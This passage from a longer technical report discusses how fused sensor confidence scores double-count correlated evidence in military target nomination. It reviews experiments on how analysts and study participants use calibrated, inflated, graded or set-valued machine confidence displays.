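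One sensor can also cue another. Suppose a radar detection scored at 80% sends a drone to look at the truck. The video is new evidence, but whoever interprets it may start from the radar's 80%. If they do, and the video has a likelihood ratio of 4, the drone report will give 94%. That score already includes the radar detection, so fusing it with the radar report counts the radar twice and gives 98.5%. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists cueing among the causes of correlated measurements, along with shared noise and reliance on the same map or prior.

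Detectors trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. Two detectors trained on the same set of images, with launchers but no pipe trucks, may both mistake a truck's pipes for a launch tube. *Confidence-Credibility Aware Weighted Ensembles of Small LLMs Outperform Large LLMs* (2025), a study of text classifiers, warns that models with the same architecture and tuning data often produce highly correlated predictions. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) measured the effect of removing two versions of one detector from a system that detects AI-generated images. Their removal did not change how well the system separated real images from generated ones, so the paper describes the system as three detectors, although it runs five.

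Some methods factor agreement between models into the score. *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts* (2026) describes Weighted Boxes Fusion, which averages the positions of overlapping boxes and adjusts the final score according to how many models contributed. If a shared weakness leads several models to make the same mistake, that mistake gets a higher score than it would if only one model made it.

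Finally, a fused result can be sent back and counted as a new source, which intelligence staff call circular reporting. *State Estimation* (2026) shows that fusing an estimate with itself halves its stated variance, although no new data has arrived. It also describes two stations that keep sending each other their estimates. Suppose both start with a score of 80% based on the same intercepted radio call. The first station sends its score to the second, which combines it with its own and gets 94%. The second sends back the 94%, which raises the first station's score to 98.5%. After one more message the second station has 99.9%, although the radio call is still the only evidence.

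### Why calibration does not solve the problem

Calibrating each source separately does not remove the dependence between sources. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) tested this with simulated errors, using probabilities that were correct for each feature of a scene individually. Treating the features as independent still made the software keep up to 4.6 times as many possible states as it needed. In this case the independence assumption produced too many possibilities rather than false certainty, so the harm depends on how the software uses the combined probabilities.

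Engineers could also calibrate the fused score against past outcomes. Suppose that half of the nominations displayed at 98.5% rest on three independent reports and half on one report repeated three times. About 89% of them will be right, so the corrected display will show 89% for all of them. That score is calibrated across the whole group, but it is about nine points too low for nominations with independent reports and about nine too high for those with a repeated report, and the analyst can't tell which kind a nomination is.

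### Tracking where reports came from

The most direct remedy is to label every report with the original observation it relies on, so that software can count that observation once, but secrecy makes this harder. Jehl reports that before the Iraq war, intelligence officials generally did not tell analysts that much of the information on weapons came from defectors linked to exile groups that wanted an American invasion. In 2004 the CIA ordered its operations officers to tell analysts more about their sources' identities and possible motives, but the order did not apply to other agencies. An anonymous code for each source could prevent some double counting without revealing names, provided every agency used the same code.

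Labels also matter when a source turns out to be bad. In May 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency warned other agencies that one defector was a fabricator, but nobody linked the warning electronically to his earlier reports. His claims then appeared in the October 2002 intelligence estimate and in Colin Powell's presentation to the United Nations. Fusion software can have the same problem, because it can remove a discredited report from a score only if it stored that report's contribution separately and recorded which later scores included it.

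Even with good labels, a rule to count each source once can discard evidence. Shao and colleagues gave four language models six reports from two sources and explained how the reports were generated. They compared the models' probabilities with the exact answers, with and without an instruction to count only the earliest report from each source. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their average squared error rose by 0.044. For a model that gave exact answers without the instruction, that increase means a typical error of about 21 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction when the reports were independent, but the instruction improved its answers by a similar amount when the reports were copies. The experiment did not test people, but an analyst who followed the same rule would discard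 the same evidence.

### Covariance intersection

When nobody knows how dependent two estimates are, covariance intersection combines them in a way that is safe for any correlation. It applies to measured quantities such as position. Let x_A and x_B be two estimates of where the truck is, and let P_A and P_B be covariance matrices that describe the size and direction of their likely errors. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the combined covariance P and position x as

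P⁻¹ = ωP_A⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P_B⁻¹

x = P[ωP_A⁻¹x_A + (1 − ω)P_B⁻¹x_B]

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and software usually picks the value that gives the smallest combined uncertainty. Fusion that assumes independence would count both estimates at full weight. Here the two weights, ω and 1 − ω, add up to 1, so combining an estimate with a copy of itself leaves the uncertainty unchanged.

For example, one sensor's typical error might be 10 metres east-west and 20 metres north-south, and the other's the reverse. If their errors are independent, the combined position has a typical error of about 9 metres in each direction. Covariance intersection gives about 13 metres, because it uses each sensor's greater accuracy in one direction but does not count their agreement as extra evidence.

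The method makes no assumption about the correlation, but it assumes that P_A and P_B are large enough to cover each sensor's real errors. If either is too small, that sensor will get too much weight and the result will be overconfident.

A similar rule for confidence scores would average the log-odds, with weights that add up to 1. Three reports of 80% would then combine to 80%, whether or not they are copies. This protects against circular reporting, but if the reports are independent, the score should be 98.5%, and an analyst who sees 80% may reject a real launcher. When engineers know that part of each error is independent, they can use split covariance intersection, which treats that part as independent and applies the conservative rule only to the rest.

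### Discounting in Dempster-Shafer methods

Dempster-Shafer methods let a source leave part of its judgement open. *Decision-oriented joint optimization of evidence fusion based on event-conditioned credibility* (2025) defines a mass function, which divides a total of 1 among sets of labels as well as single labels. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) applies this to aircraft. If the classifiers cannot tell a bomber from a civilian airliner, the system can report "bomber or airliner" until more evidence arrives.

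Discounting moves some of a source's mass to Ω, the full list of possible labels, which represents "could be anything". For a discount rate α between 0 and 1:

m′(A) = (1 − α)m(A) for every set A except Ω

m′(Ω) = (1 − α)m(Ω) + α

Suppose each of our three reports puts a mass of 0.8 on "launcher" and leaves 0.2 on Ω. The 0.2 doesn't count against a launcher, so these masses are not probabilities. Dempster's rule, which assumes that the reports are independent, puts 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992 on "launcher". If the second and third reports are discounted by half, each puts 0.4 on "launcher", and the combined mass falls to 1 − 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.928. Discounting them completely leaves the first report's 0.8.

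Someone has to choose the rate α, and basing it on a source's reliability will not correct for copying. If three reports repeat the same reliable intercept, the intercept is still reliable, but two of the reports should be given no weight. Under the cautious rule, which Shao and colleagues mention as a method for overlapping evidence, adding a copy leaves the judgement unchanged. Like covariance intersection, the rule may give too little weight to real corroboration.

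### Learned weights and waiting for more sources

Engineers can fit the weights to data if they have enough past cases in which every source reported and the truth is known. Lassahn's system did this in 1997 by adjusting the weights until the output matched labelled scenes as closely as possible. The equations could break down when two inputs contained the same information, so he advised deleting one.

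On one test set in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, fusion with learned weights was right about 95% of the time, compared with 87% for averaging the scores and 72% for taking the highest score. Taking the highest score avoids double counting, since three copies of 80% remain 80%, but it also let through 396 false positives from a single detector that raised too many alarms. The study also found that missing inputs caused trouble for learned fusion if the researchers had not fitted the model to such cases.

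Commanders can require more sources to agree before acting, but this takes time. In a simulated command system in *Decision Age* (2026), the information used in a decision averaged 0.75 seconds old when any one source was enough and 7.10 seconds old when all had to agree. If the later sources only repeat the first, waiting for them makes the information older without adding evidence.

### Whether people notice shared sources

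Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people correct for repeated evidence when they have the information to do so. The participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, estimated the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced an unbiased estimate. One group saw all four estimates, while the other saw computer A's estimate and three averages, each of A's estimate and one other computer's. Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knew A's estimate could work out the others from the averages.

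In one round the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best answer was their mean, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. A person who averaged those would answer 9.88, which is too high because A's 12 contributes to all four numbers. The median answers were 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

Answers differed significantly between the groups in nine of ten rounds, always in the direction expected from double counting. Participants had read exactly how the numbers were made and had passed a test on calculating such averages. Most people either corrected fully for the overlap or ignored it. Tripling the payment made people spend longer on the task but did not reduce the error.

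The error depended heavily on the number of messages. It disappeared with two computers and one average, but returned when participants saw four messages based on the same two computers, although the arithmetic was no harder. On a scale from 0 (full correction) to 1 (complete neglect), the extra messages raised average neglect by 0.34. Drawing attention to the overlap reduced the error. When the sources overlapped in only half of the rounds, and the instructions told people to watch which kind they were in, average neglect in the overlapping rounds fell by 0.25, from 0.54. A hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries did had a similar effect.

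Agreement between sources can also make people more confident. Enke and Zimmermann cite Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 point that correlated sources tend to give consistent signals, which may create an "illusion of validity". Three separate sensors will sometimes disagree even about a real launcher, but three copies of an intercept always agree, so an analyst who judges a nomination by how well the reports agree will tend to trust the copies more.

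Target analysts have more experience with sources than students do, but they rarely get such a clear account of how their reports were produced. The Iraq case doesn't show whether they would use one, since the analysts there lacked the source information they needed. The direction of the error may also differ. In the Bonn experiment, A's estimate could be too high or too low, so double counting did not bias answers on average. Target analysts see an object because the reports suggest it is a target, so double counting will mostly raise its score.

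### What a display would have to show

A display with only "launcher, 98%" does not show whether the sources are independent, since the same number could come from three sensors or from one intercept. Adding "three sources agree" may make the problem worse, because the agreement has already raised the score and the analyst may count it again as a reason to accept.

To discount a repeated source, the analyst needs to see the original observations behind the reports, with the time and sensor of each. The display should also show which reports drew on others, which sensor cued which, and whether any detectors shared training data. It needs to give the starting odds and show how the score changes when the analyst removes an observation. In our example, with even starting odds, the screen might read "80%. One radio intercept, reported by three agencies. Would be 98% if the reports were independent."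 Since extra messages led to more neglect in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment, the three agency reports should probably appear as one entry that the analyst can open.

Often nobody records whether the reports share a source. The display could then show a range, from 80% if the reports are copies to 98% if they are independent. A range that wide would at least give the analyst a reason not to accept the nomination on the score alone.

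A record of sources would not show that the same pipes misled both the radar and the drone camera. To catch that error, the analyst has to look for evidence that a truck full of pipes could not produce, such as radio traffic from a launcher crew at that spot.

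## What people do with a displayed score

Suppose engineers have solved every problem described so far, and the scores on the analyst's screen are perfectly calibrated. Suppose also that the software makes 1,000 nominations and assigns each nomination one of three possible scores.

| Score | Nominations | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 475 | 25 |
| 80% | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| 40% | 200 | 80 | 120 |
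| Total | 1,000 | 795 | 205 |

The best argument for displaying scores is the 40% row, which holds a fifth of the nominations but 120 of the 205 wrong ones. If the analyst has time to examine 200 nominations closely, a random selection would include about 41 wrong ones, while the 200 in the 40% row include 120.

But an analyst who accepts every nomination scored at 80% or above accepts 800, of which 85 are wrong. This happens even when the scores are well calibrated, because the analyst can use them to work out how many nominations are wrong, but not which ones. Likewise, the 87% score on our pipe truck doesn't show whether that nomination is wrong.

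### Combining the score with a look at the picture

The analyst can also judge the pictures. The analyst with the plain box in the earlier example accepts 75% of right nominations and rejects 70% of wrong ones by eye, and we assume these error rates are the same at every score. The result depends heavily on how the analyst uses the scores.

| What the analyst does | Wrong ones passed on | Rejection rate | Right ones rejected |
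|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every picture and ignores the scores | about 62 | 70% | 25% |
| Accepts 80% and above, rejects 40%, looks at no pictures | 85 | 59% | 10% |
| Accepts 80% and above, judges the pictures at 40% | 121 | 41% | 3% |
| Accepts 95%, judges the pictures at 80%, rejects 40% | 43 | 79% | 18% |

The analyst makes the most correct decisions, 86% of the total, by judging only the pictures scored 40%, compared with 74% by judging every picture. This analyst rejects wrong nominations 2.8 times as often as right ones (70% against 25%), so by Bayes' rule a verdict of "truck" divides the odds that the nomination is right by 2.8. At a score of 95%, the odds fall from 19:1 to about 7:1, and at 80% they fall from 4:1 to 1.4:1. In both cases the nomination is still more likely right than wrong, so accepting it produces more correct decisions, and the picture changes the decision only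 at 40%.

An analyst can therefore make the best possible use of perfect scores and still reject far fewer wrong nominations than before. The last row of the table shows the best policy if forwarding a wrong nomination is five times as bad as losing a right one, and this policy raises the rejection rate for wrong nominations to 79%. Sensitivity is about the same under both policies, with a d′ of about 1.7, compared with 1.2 by eye alone. The scores help the analyst tell launchers from trucks, but whether more or fewer trucks reach the target list depends on the analyst's criterion.

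Even the cautious policy lets through all 25 wrong nominations scored at 95%. To justify rejecting one of them on accuracy alone, the analyst would need evidence at least 19 times as common among wrong nominations as among right ones. The open end of a steel pipe might be strong enough evidence, but the analyst has to examine the picture to find it, and a score of 95% is a reason to spend that time elsewhere.

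### Calibration without resolution

A system that scores every nomination 80%, and is right 80% of the time, is calibrated but has no resolution, like the earlier system that scored every nomination 71.3%. An analyst who accepts everything scored 80% or above accepts all 200 wrong nominations in every 1,000, because the score on each box only repeats the system's stated reliability.

For calibrated scores, a common measure of resolution is

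resolution = Σ (nominations at this score / all nominations) × (share right at this score − share right overall)²

Resolution is zero for the constant score and 0.043 for the 1,000 nominations above. It would reach 0.163 if every score were either 0% or 100% and always correct, so the example has about a quarter of the possible resolution. Nearly three-quarters of that comes from the 40% row. The 80% row contributes almost nothing because 79.5% of all the nominations are right, and an analyst who knows that figure gains almost nothing from seeing 80% beside a box.

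A display threshold can remove most of the scores' resolution before the analyst sees them. If the display hides boxes scored below 50%, the 40% row disappears. Of the remaining 800 nominations, 89% are right, but their scores have only about 6% of the resolution possible for that set. This makes the scores far less useful for deciding which nominations to doubt. A buyer should therefore ask for resolution above the threshold, as well as calibration.

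### Scores in experiments

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested calibrated confidence scores on 72 crowd workers in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. Each participant read eight facts about a person from the 1994 US census and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then chose between their own prediction and the machine's. Half also saw the machine's confidence score. After each case, everyone learned whether they and the machine had been right.

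When the machine's confidence was above 80%, people who saw the score switched to its answer more often than people who did not, but below 80% there was little difference. People who did not see scores switched at about the same rate whatever the machine's confidence. The pattern held even for participants who had to decide whether to hand the case to the machine without seeing its prediction.

Final accuracy did not improve. The participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the machine 75%, and the machine was more accurate than they were at every score level. People who doubted a low-scored prediction, such as the 40% row in our example, therefore had no better answer to replace it with. Zhang and colleagues did not report acceptance of wrong advice separately, but the extra acceptance came at high scores, where errors look least suspicious.

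Pilots benefited more from a displayed score. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports a flight simulator experiment in which 30 instructor pilots used an aid that detected ice on the aircraft and helped them respond. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The rest saw its confidence, continually updated, during each of 28 approaches. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

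An analyst would want this comparison between a stated reliability and a score for the individual case. But a pilot who responds wrongly to ice can feel the aircraft handle badly a few seconds later, whereas an analyst who accepts a pipe truck as a target gets no such correction. *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* reports an earlier experiment with 27 pilots, in which accurate information improved their handling of ice and inaccurate information made it worse than having no aid. Inaccurate information was particularly harmful when the display recommended an action instead of describing the aircraft's condition.

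*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) describes an image experiment in which the quality of the machine also mattered. The 135 participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as bears, boats and clocks. They answered alone, saw a classifier's advice, and answered again. One group saw only the classifier's top label. The other saw all 16 labels in shades of green, darker for higher scores.

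The shading raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best of three classifiers and lowered them by 23% with the worst. Someone who would be right 70% of the time without the shading would be right 73% of the time with it when using the best classifier, and 64% when using the worst. The shading made no significant difference with the medium classifier. People shown the shading also changed their first answer more often with the worst classifier, so they relied more on the poorest advice. With the best classifier, they changed it less often and still did better, perhaps because the shading helped them see when to keep an answer they were sure of.

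The researchers suspect poor calibration, because the worst classifier also had the least believable scores, but they couldn't separate its effect from that of poor accuracy. The shading also showed the classifier's alternative labels, which the other group never saw, so the result may not be due to the scores alone. A target analyst is likely to face both faults together. A detector used in snow for the first time can lose accuracy and calibration at once, so its scores can become less reliable when the analyst most needs a warning.

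More recent work has mostly found that additions to the display change how often people accept advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested several ways of presenting advice that was right 75% of the time. The richer displays did not help people distinguish right advice from wrong. With one display, people followed 67.8% of right advice and overrode 43.8% of wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4% and overrode 35.4%. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.3 for the first display and 0.4 for the second, with a markedly lower criterion for accepting advice with the second.

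*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports 10 experiments in which people checked whether AI-written sentences were factually correct, with varying help from an AI assistant. Help that included the machine's verdict and confidence score caused overreliance, while search results and selected evidence without a verdict did not. Because the verdict and score were shown together, the overreliance may come from the verdict rather than the score. However, a target nomination always includes a verdict, which is the label on the box.

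### Scores that run high

Real detectors tend to give inflated scores, and people rarely notice. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to say whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Each person answered, saw the machine's answer with a confidence score, and then decided whether to change their own. The machine was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average score was 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third. Participants never learned which answers were correct.

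When the average score was 80% instead of the correct 70%, the rate at which people switched to wrong advice rose from 28% to 41%. The machine's advice then improved their accuracy by 7.2 points, compared with 11.9 points when the average score was correct. Only 26% of the people who saw inflated scores recognised them as too high. This 10-point inflation was slightly smaller than the average gap in the invented detector record given earlier. Scores that were too low led people to accept less of the machine's correct advice.

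Li and colleagues used "well calibrated" to mean only that the average score matched the machine's overall accuracy. Individual scores varied by up to 15 points around that average. Scores could meet this standard without helping anyone tell correct answers from wrong ones, so the experiment is better evidence that inflated scores do harm than that good scores help.

Another 126 people did the same task after the researchers told them whether the scores ran high, ran low or were accurate, and gave them the correct answers for 10 practice photographs. Of those shown inflated scores, 74% now recognised that the scores were too high, and their rate of switching to wrong advice was 32%, compared with 41% among people who had not been told. They also accepted less correct advice, so their overall accuracy was not significantly better. They had come to distrust the machine's answers as well as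 its scores, although the answers were as accurate as before.

An analyst might accept that trade-off if a wrong target is much worse than a missed one. But most of the benefit seems to come from greater caution. Ideally, an analyst warned that "scores run about 10 points high" would read 90% as 80%, but these participants became more reluctant to accept anything.

One experiment seems to recommend inflating scores. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, modelled how people responded to advice and then searched for the distortion of the scores that would make final answers most accurate. If A is the log-odds of the original score, the displayed score is

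1 / (1 + e^(−sign(A)(α|A| + β)))

The advice concerned questions with two possible answers, and the sign of A shows which one the machine rated more likely. The formula never changes that sign. The setting α controls how steeply the displayed score rises, and β sets its minimum. With α and β both equal to 1, the formula would raise a score just above 50% to 73%, and a score of 80% to 92%.

The researchers tried their distortion on four tasks, with about 50 people in each. Participants dated paintings, recognised cities, spotted sarcasm and guessed incomes. Average accuracy after the advice rose on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat of the painting and city tasks with British participants, the gains were 8.5 and 1.7 points.

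The disagreement with Li and colleagues is smaller than it looks. The "AI" in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiment was the average answer of earlier participants, and it was right on 90% of the paintings and 87% of the cities. Individuals working alone were right on 64% and 71%. People who are much less accurate than their adviser gain accuracy from nearly any push towards accepting its advice. In Li and colleagues' experiment the machine was right 70% of the time and people 65%, so people had much less to gain from accepting its advice.

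Vodrahalli and colleagues did not separately report how people treated wrong advice. They acknowledge that the distortion can mislead users and say the method is not suitable for practical use. In target review, the method's minimum score would hide the most useful part of the display, the very low scores that mark the worst nominations.

### Percentages, frequencies and graded alarms

Zhang and colleagues wrote their scores as frequencies, typically stating that the prediction was correct "*N times out of 10* on individuals similar to this one". They chose this form because earlier research had found that people understand frequencies better than probabilities, but they did not compare it with a percentage.

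In target review, a frequency such as "Of 100 nominations like this one, 87 were right" also prompts analysts to ask which nominations count as similar, which a bare 87% does not. If the 100 nominations all came from a valley where launchers were common, the analyst has grounds to discount the number in a valley where launchers are rare.

Bands such as "high" and "low" discard information, though sometimes not much. Merging the 95% and 80% rows of our example into one "high" band would lose about a tenth of the resolution. The analyst could still follow any policy that treats those rows alike, but not the cautious policy, which accepts at 95%, checks the pictures at 80%, and had the highest rejection rate. Where to draw the bands therefore depends on how bad a wrong nomination is, which engineers can't determine from the detector's test results.

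Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared a two-level alarm with a four-level one. Eighteen students searched X-ray images of bags for guns, knives and other forbidden items, with a simulated detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The two-level alarm showed "Danger" or "Safe". The four-level alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for when the detector's confidence was lower.

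At 90% reliability, students did significantly worse with the graded alarm than with the simple alarm, although the extra grades should have helped. The simple alarm showed "Danger" on 34 of every 100 bags, 7 of them harmless. The graded alarm showed "Danger" on 27 bags, 3 of them harmless, and "Warning" on 7 bags, 4 of them harmless, so more than half of the false alarms were in a small, clearly marked group. Students using the graded alarm had an average d′ of 1.87, below the 2.56 of the detector alone, so they would have done better by never overruling it. At 70% and 80% reliability, the difference between the alarms was not significant.

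Each level of reliability had only six students, so a few confused people could have produced this result. It still shows that engineers can't assume a finer-grained display leads to better decisions. The students practiced on only 10 images and may not have learned how often each message was right. A display of "Warning (3 in 7 are real)" would have given them that information directly.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to accept advice, without improving accuracy. Describing an object as "possibly a launcher" in an explanation could make analysts less likely to accept both correct nominations of launchers and wrong nominations of pipe trucks.

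### Sets of possible labels

Conformal prediction displays a set of labels instead of one, and sizes the set so that it contains the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Engineers start with n labelled examples that the network has not trained on. For each one they calculate a mismatch, which is 1 minus the score that the network gave to the true label. They sort these mismatches from smallest to largest, and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it q. For a new object, the software displays every label k that satisfies

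1 − score(k) ≤ q

With 999 examples, q is the 900th smallest mismatch. If q is 0.92, the software displays every label that scores at least 8%. Our truck scored 87% for "missile launcher", 11% for "tank" and 2% for "armoured car", so the screen would show "missile launcher or tank".

The method guarantees that, on average, at least 90% of such sets contain the true label if the new objects come from the same source as the labelled examples. Strictly, the examples and the new object must be exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. The guarantee does not require calibrated scores. If a network gives high scores to wrong labels, the true labels score low and the mismatches grow, so the method produces larger sets.

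An analyst could easily overestimate what the 90% guarantees. The set for our truck is wrong because it can contain only listed labels, and "pipe truck" is not one of them. The guarantee also fails under distribution shift, for instance if the labelled examples come from a desert and the new objects are in snow.

The 90% rate also doesn't necessarily hold for sets of each size. Suppose the software processes 1,000 objects and 900 of the sets contain the true label, as promised. If 600 of the sets have a single label, 80 of those might be wrong, along with 20 of the larger sets. Single labels would then be right only 87% of the time, even though they look like the software's firmest answers.

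The problem gets worse when targets are rare. In the valley with 10 launchers among 2,000 candidates, the guarantee allows about 200 wrong sets, even if engineers add "other vehicle" to the list of labels. If 20 of those wrong sets belong to trucks and contain only "missile launcher", false launchers outnumber real ones by at least two to one. The guarantee applies to all the candidates the software examines, not specifically to the ones it nominates for the analyst to review. Engineers can set a separate guarantee for each true label, which would limit how many trucks get a wrong set. That still wouldn't guarantee what share of nominations are right, because the share depends on how common launchers are among the candidates.

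Larger sets could at least give the analyst a reason to compare alternatives, but *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) suggests that this may not be enough. It tested a related display that showed people a model's two best answers to 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. The display always gives two answers and carries no guarantee. It raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions the model had answered correctly. On the 76 the model had answered wrongly, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

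### Independent knowledge and feedback

Even scores with good resolution help only if the person can do something useful with a doubtful case. People did this well in an earlier experiment by Tejeda Lemus and colleagues, *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (2022), in which 132 people sorted distorted photographs into the same 16 categories. They saw a classifier's shaded scores beside most of the pictures and no advice beside the rest.

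People did better with the classifier than without it, even when it was less accurate than they were. Their results came close to a demanding upper limit, which counts an image as correct whenever either the person or the classifier got it right alone. When their own confidence was low, they did far better than they would have by always following the classifier. The researchers credit participants' familiarity with everyday objects, having to state their confidence in each answer, and seeing the correct answer after every image. The classifier was always shown with its scores, so how much the scores contributed is unknown.

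These participants could recognise a bear without help, and had a fair idea of when they could not. Zhang and colleagues' participants had no comparable knowledge of strangers' incomes. The researchers tried to give them some by withholding marital status from one version of the machine and telling participants that they had this extra fact. This did not significantly change how much they trusted the machine. The extra fact may have been worth little, since the machine was only one point less accurate without it. An analyst who knows what pipe trucks look like on radar, or that a construction company works in the valley, has more useful knowledge.

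People's confidence in their own knowledge also affects whether they take advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 disagreements between 27 people and a machine. The people adopted the machine's answer 82% of the time when their own confidence was lowest and 36% when it was highest. This post hoc analysis doesn't show that confident people were right to resist. But it suggests that an analyst unsure about radar images will often accept a nomination that a more confident colleague would examine further.

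People can learn from feedback how much to trust a confidence score. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants repeatedly predicted whether a machine's answer was correct from its confidence score alone, and they learned to compensate for scores that were systematically wrong. In the study's model, they adjusted both how much they trusted the machine in general and how strongly they responded to differences in its scores. Only the second adjustment could help an analyst separate good nominations from bad ones.

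Experience with a model can also outweigh its displayed score. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, Rechkemmer and Yin found that a model's stated confidence influenced what people believed about its answers, but the accuracy people had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted those answers. This protects analysts against inflated scores if the outcomes they have observed are representative.

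Analysts will find it hard to get enough outcomes to check a score's accuracy. If nominations scored at 80% are really right 70% of the time, an analyst needs about 80 known outcomes at that score before chance becomes an unlikely explanation for the gap. Participants in the shading experiments were shown the correct answer 192 times in one sitting. A target analyst may wait weeks for one outcome, and the known outcomes will be mostly for nominations that someone accepted and followed up. If nobody revisits the rejected nominations, the analyst may find out about a pipe truck accepted by mistake, but not about a launcher rejected by mistake.

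## What scores did in target recognition experiments

Target recognition experiments come closer to an analyst's work than experiments in which people with no training in the task judged city photographs or strangers' incomes. They use radar, sonar or overhead images, and a few tested trained analysts or soldiers. In two experiments with expert radar analysts, information about the machine's reliability changed how readily the analysts marked an object as a target, but did not clearly help them tell targets from other objects. Scores helped more when people had a lot to look at and little time, and could recognise the object once they looked.

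### Telling analysts how reliable the machine is

Setter and colleagues built their test scenes by inserting radar images of single objects into background images. Each scene held 10 to 18 objects, both targets and distractors, and the researchers arranged the targets according to common combat doctrine. The 12 Israeli Air Force analysts clicked on every object they thought was a target.

A simulated recognition system drew red rectangles around some of the objects. In one block of 12 scenes, 80% of the rectangles marked real targets, compared with 50% and 33% in the other two blocks. The researchers told the analysts which percentage applied. The analysts also worked through mirror images of the scenes without rectangles, which gave a baseline for each block.

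| Share of rectangles that were right | Targets marked, without → with rectangles | Distractors marked, without → with rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 57.6% → 71.0% | 17.7% → 27.3% |
| 50% | 69.1% → 68.6% | 23.6% → 23.3% |
| 33% | 65.9% → 52.4% | 25.8% → 20.8% |

With the 80% system, the hit rate rose by 13.4 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 9.6. If the scenes held as many distractors as targets, the analysts marked about seven extra distractors for every ten extra targets. With the 33% system, the analysts became more cautious and marked fewer targets and distractors.

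These changes are almost entirely shifts in the criterion. When calculated from the averages in the table, the criterion fell from 0.37 to 0.03 with the 80% system, while d′ went from 1.12 to 1.16. With the 33% system, the criterion rose from 0.12 to 0.38. Setter and colleagues calculated d′ separately for each analyst. The signs of their printed differences in d′ do not match their other results, but they describe the differences as close to zero at all three reliability levels and found that reliability had no significant effect on them.

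The experiment's false alarm rate doesn't show how often analysts rejected wrong nominations, because it covers all the distractors in a scene, including those without rectangles. Every analyst heard the true figure, so the shift could be a response to the figure or to the quality of the rectangles. The effect on false alarms was borderline (p < 0.051).

The study also had only 12 participants, each of whom tried two displays. An experiment of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between displays only if the average difference is at least about 0.9 times its standard deviation across people. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that experts change their criterion, since that effect was large enough to detect in 12 people, but weak evidence that their sensitivity stays exactly the same.

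Later work varied a recognition system's false alarm rate and, separately, whether people were told that rate. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had 70 students look for mines in sonar images of the seafloor. Half of the images contained an artificial mine that the researchers had inserted. A simulated recognition system, which was right on 83% of the images, drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. At one setting, it gave false alarms on 12% of the images without mines and missed 22% of the mines. At the other, it gave false alarms on 24% and missed 10%. The researchers told one group of students the false alarm rate before each block but did not tell the other group.

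When the machine raised more alarms, students who had not heard the rate also became more willing to say "mine", and their criterion fell from 1.12 to 1.01. Among students who knew the rate, the criterion hardly changed (1.12 and 1.09). These students also trusted the machine more, but their sensitivity was no better.

The information seems to have moved the criterion in Haifa, but in the mine experiment it kept the criterion steady. These results are compatible because the quality of the rectangles changed much less there. Based on the numbers of hits and false alarms in the mine experiment, 87% of the rectangles were right at the first setting and 79% at the second, so a student who knew what had changed had little reason to behave differently.

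The machine did not help either group much. The students were right on 84% of the images in their second block without it, compared with 81% and 82% with it at its two settings. At the setting with more false alarms, their sensitivity was significantly lower than in that second unaided block. If a person who is right 84% of the time and a machine that is right 83% of the time make independent errors, the best combination of the two would be right about 90% of the time.

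Knocton and colleagues cite earlier work on combat identification aids, including papers by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) and by Dzindolet and colleagues (2001). They conclude from the wider research on automation that people who know how reliable an aid is tend to rely on it more appropriately. The steadier criterion in their experiment fits that conclusion but did not lead to better detection.

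The number that Knocton and colleagues gave the students may be part of the reason. It was the false alarm rate, the share of mine-free images that get a rectangle, which was 24%. To judge a rectangle, the students needed the share of rectangles that are wrong, which was 21% in the experiment. If only one image in 50 had contained a mine, that share would have been about 93%, but the students would still have been told 24%. Knocton and colleagues recommend testing the share of alarms that are right as an alternative.

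### Scores on individual objects

A second University of Haifa study, *Encoding and Displaying ATR Designations in SAR Images*, tested a score for each object, which Setter and colleagues had only proposed. (ATR stands for automatic target recognition.) Twelve expert analysts saw radar images with three kinds of marking. One was a plain ellipse around each object the system had picked out. The other two also showed whether the system's confidence was below 0.70, about 0.80 or over 0.90, one with a number and the other through its shape.

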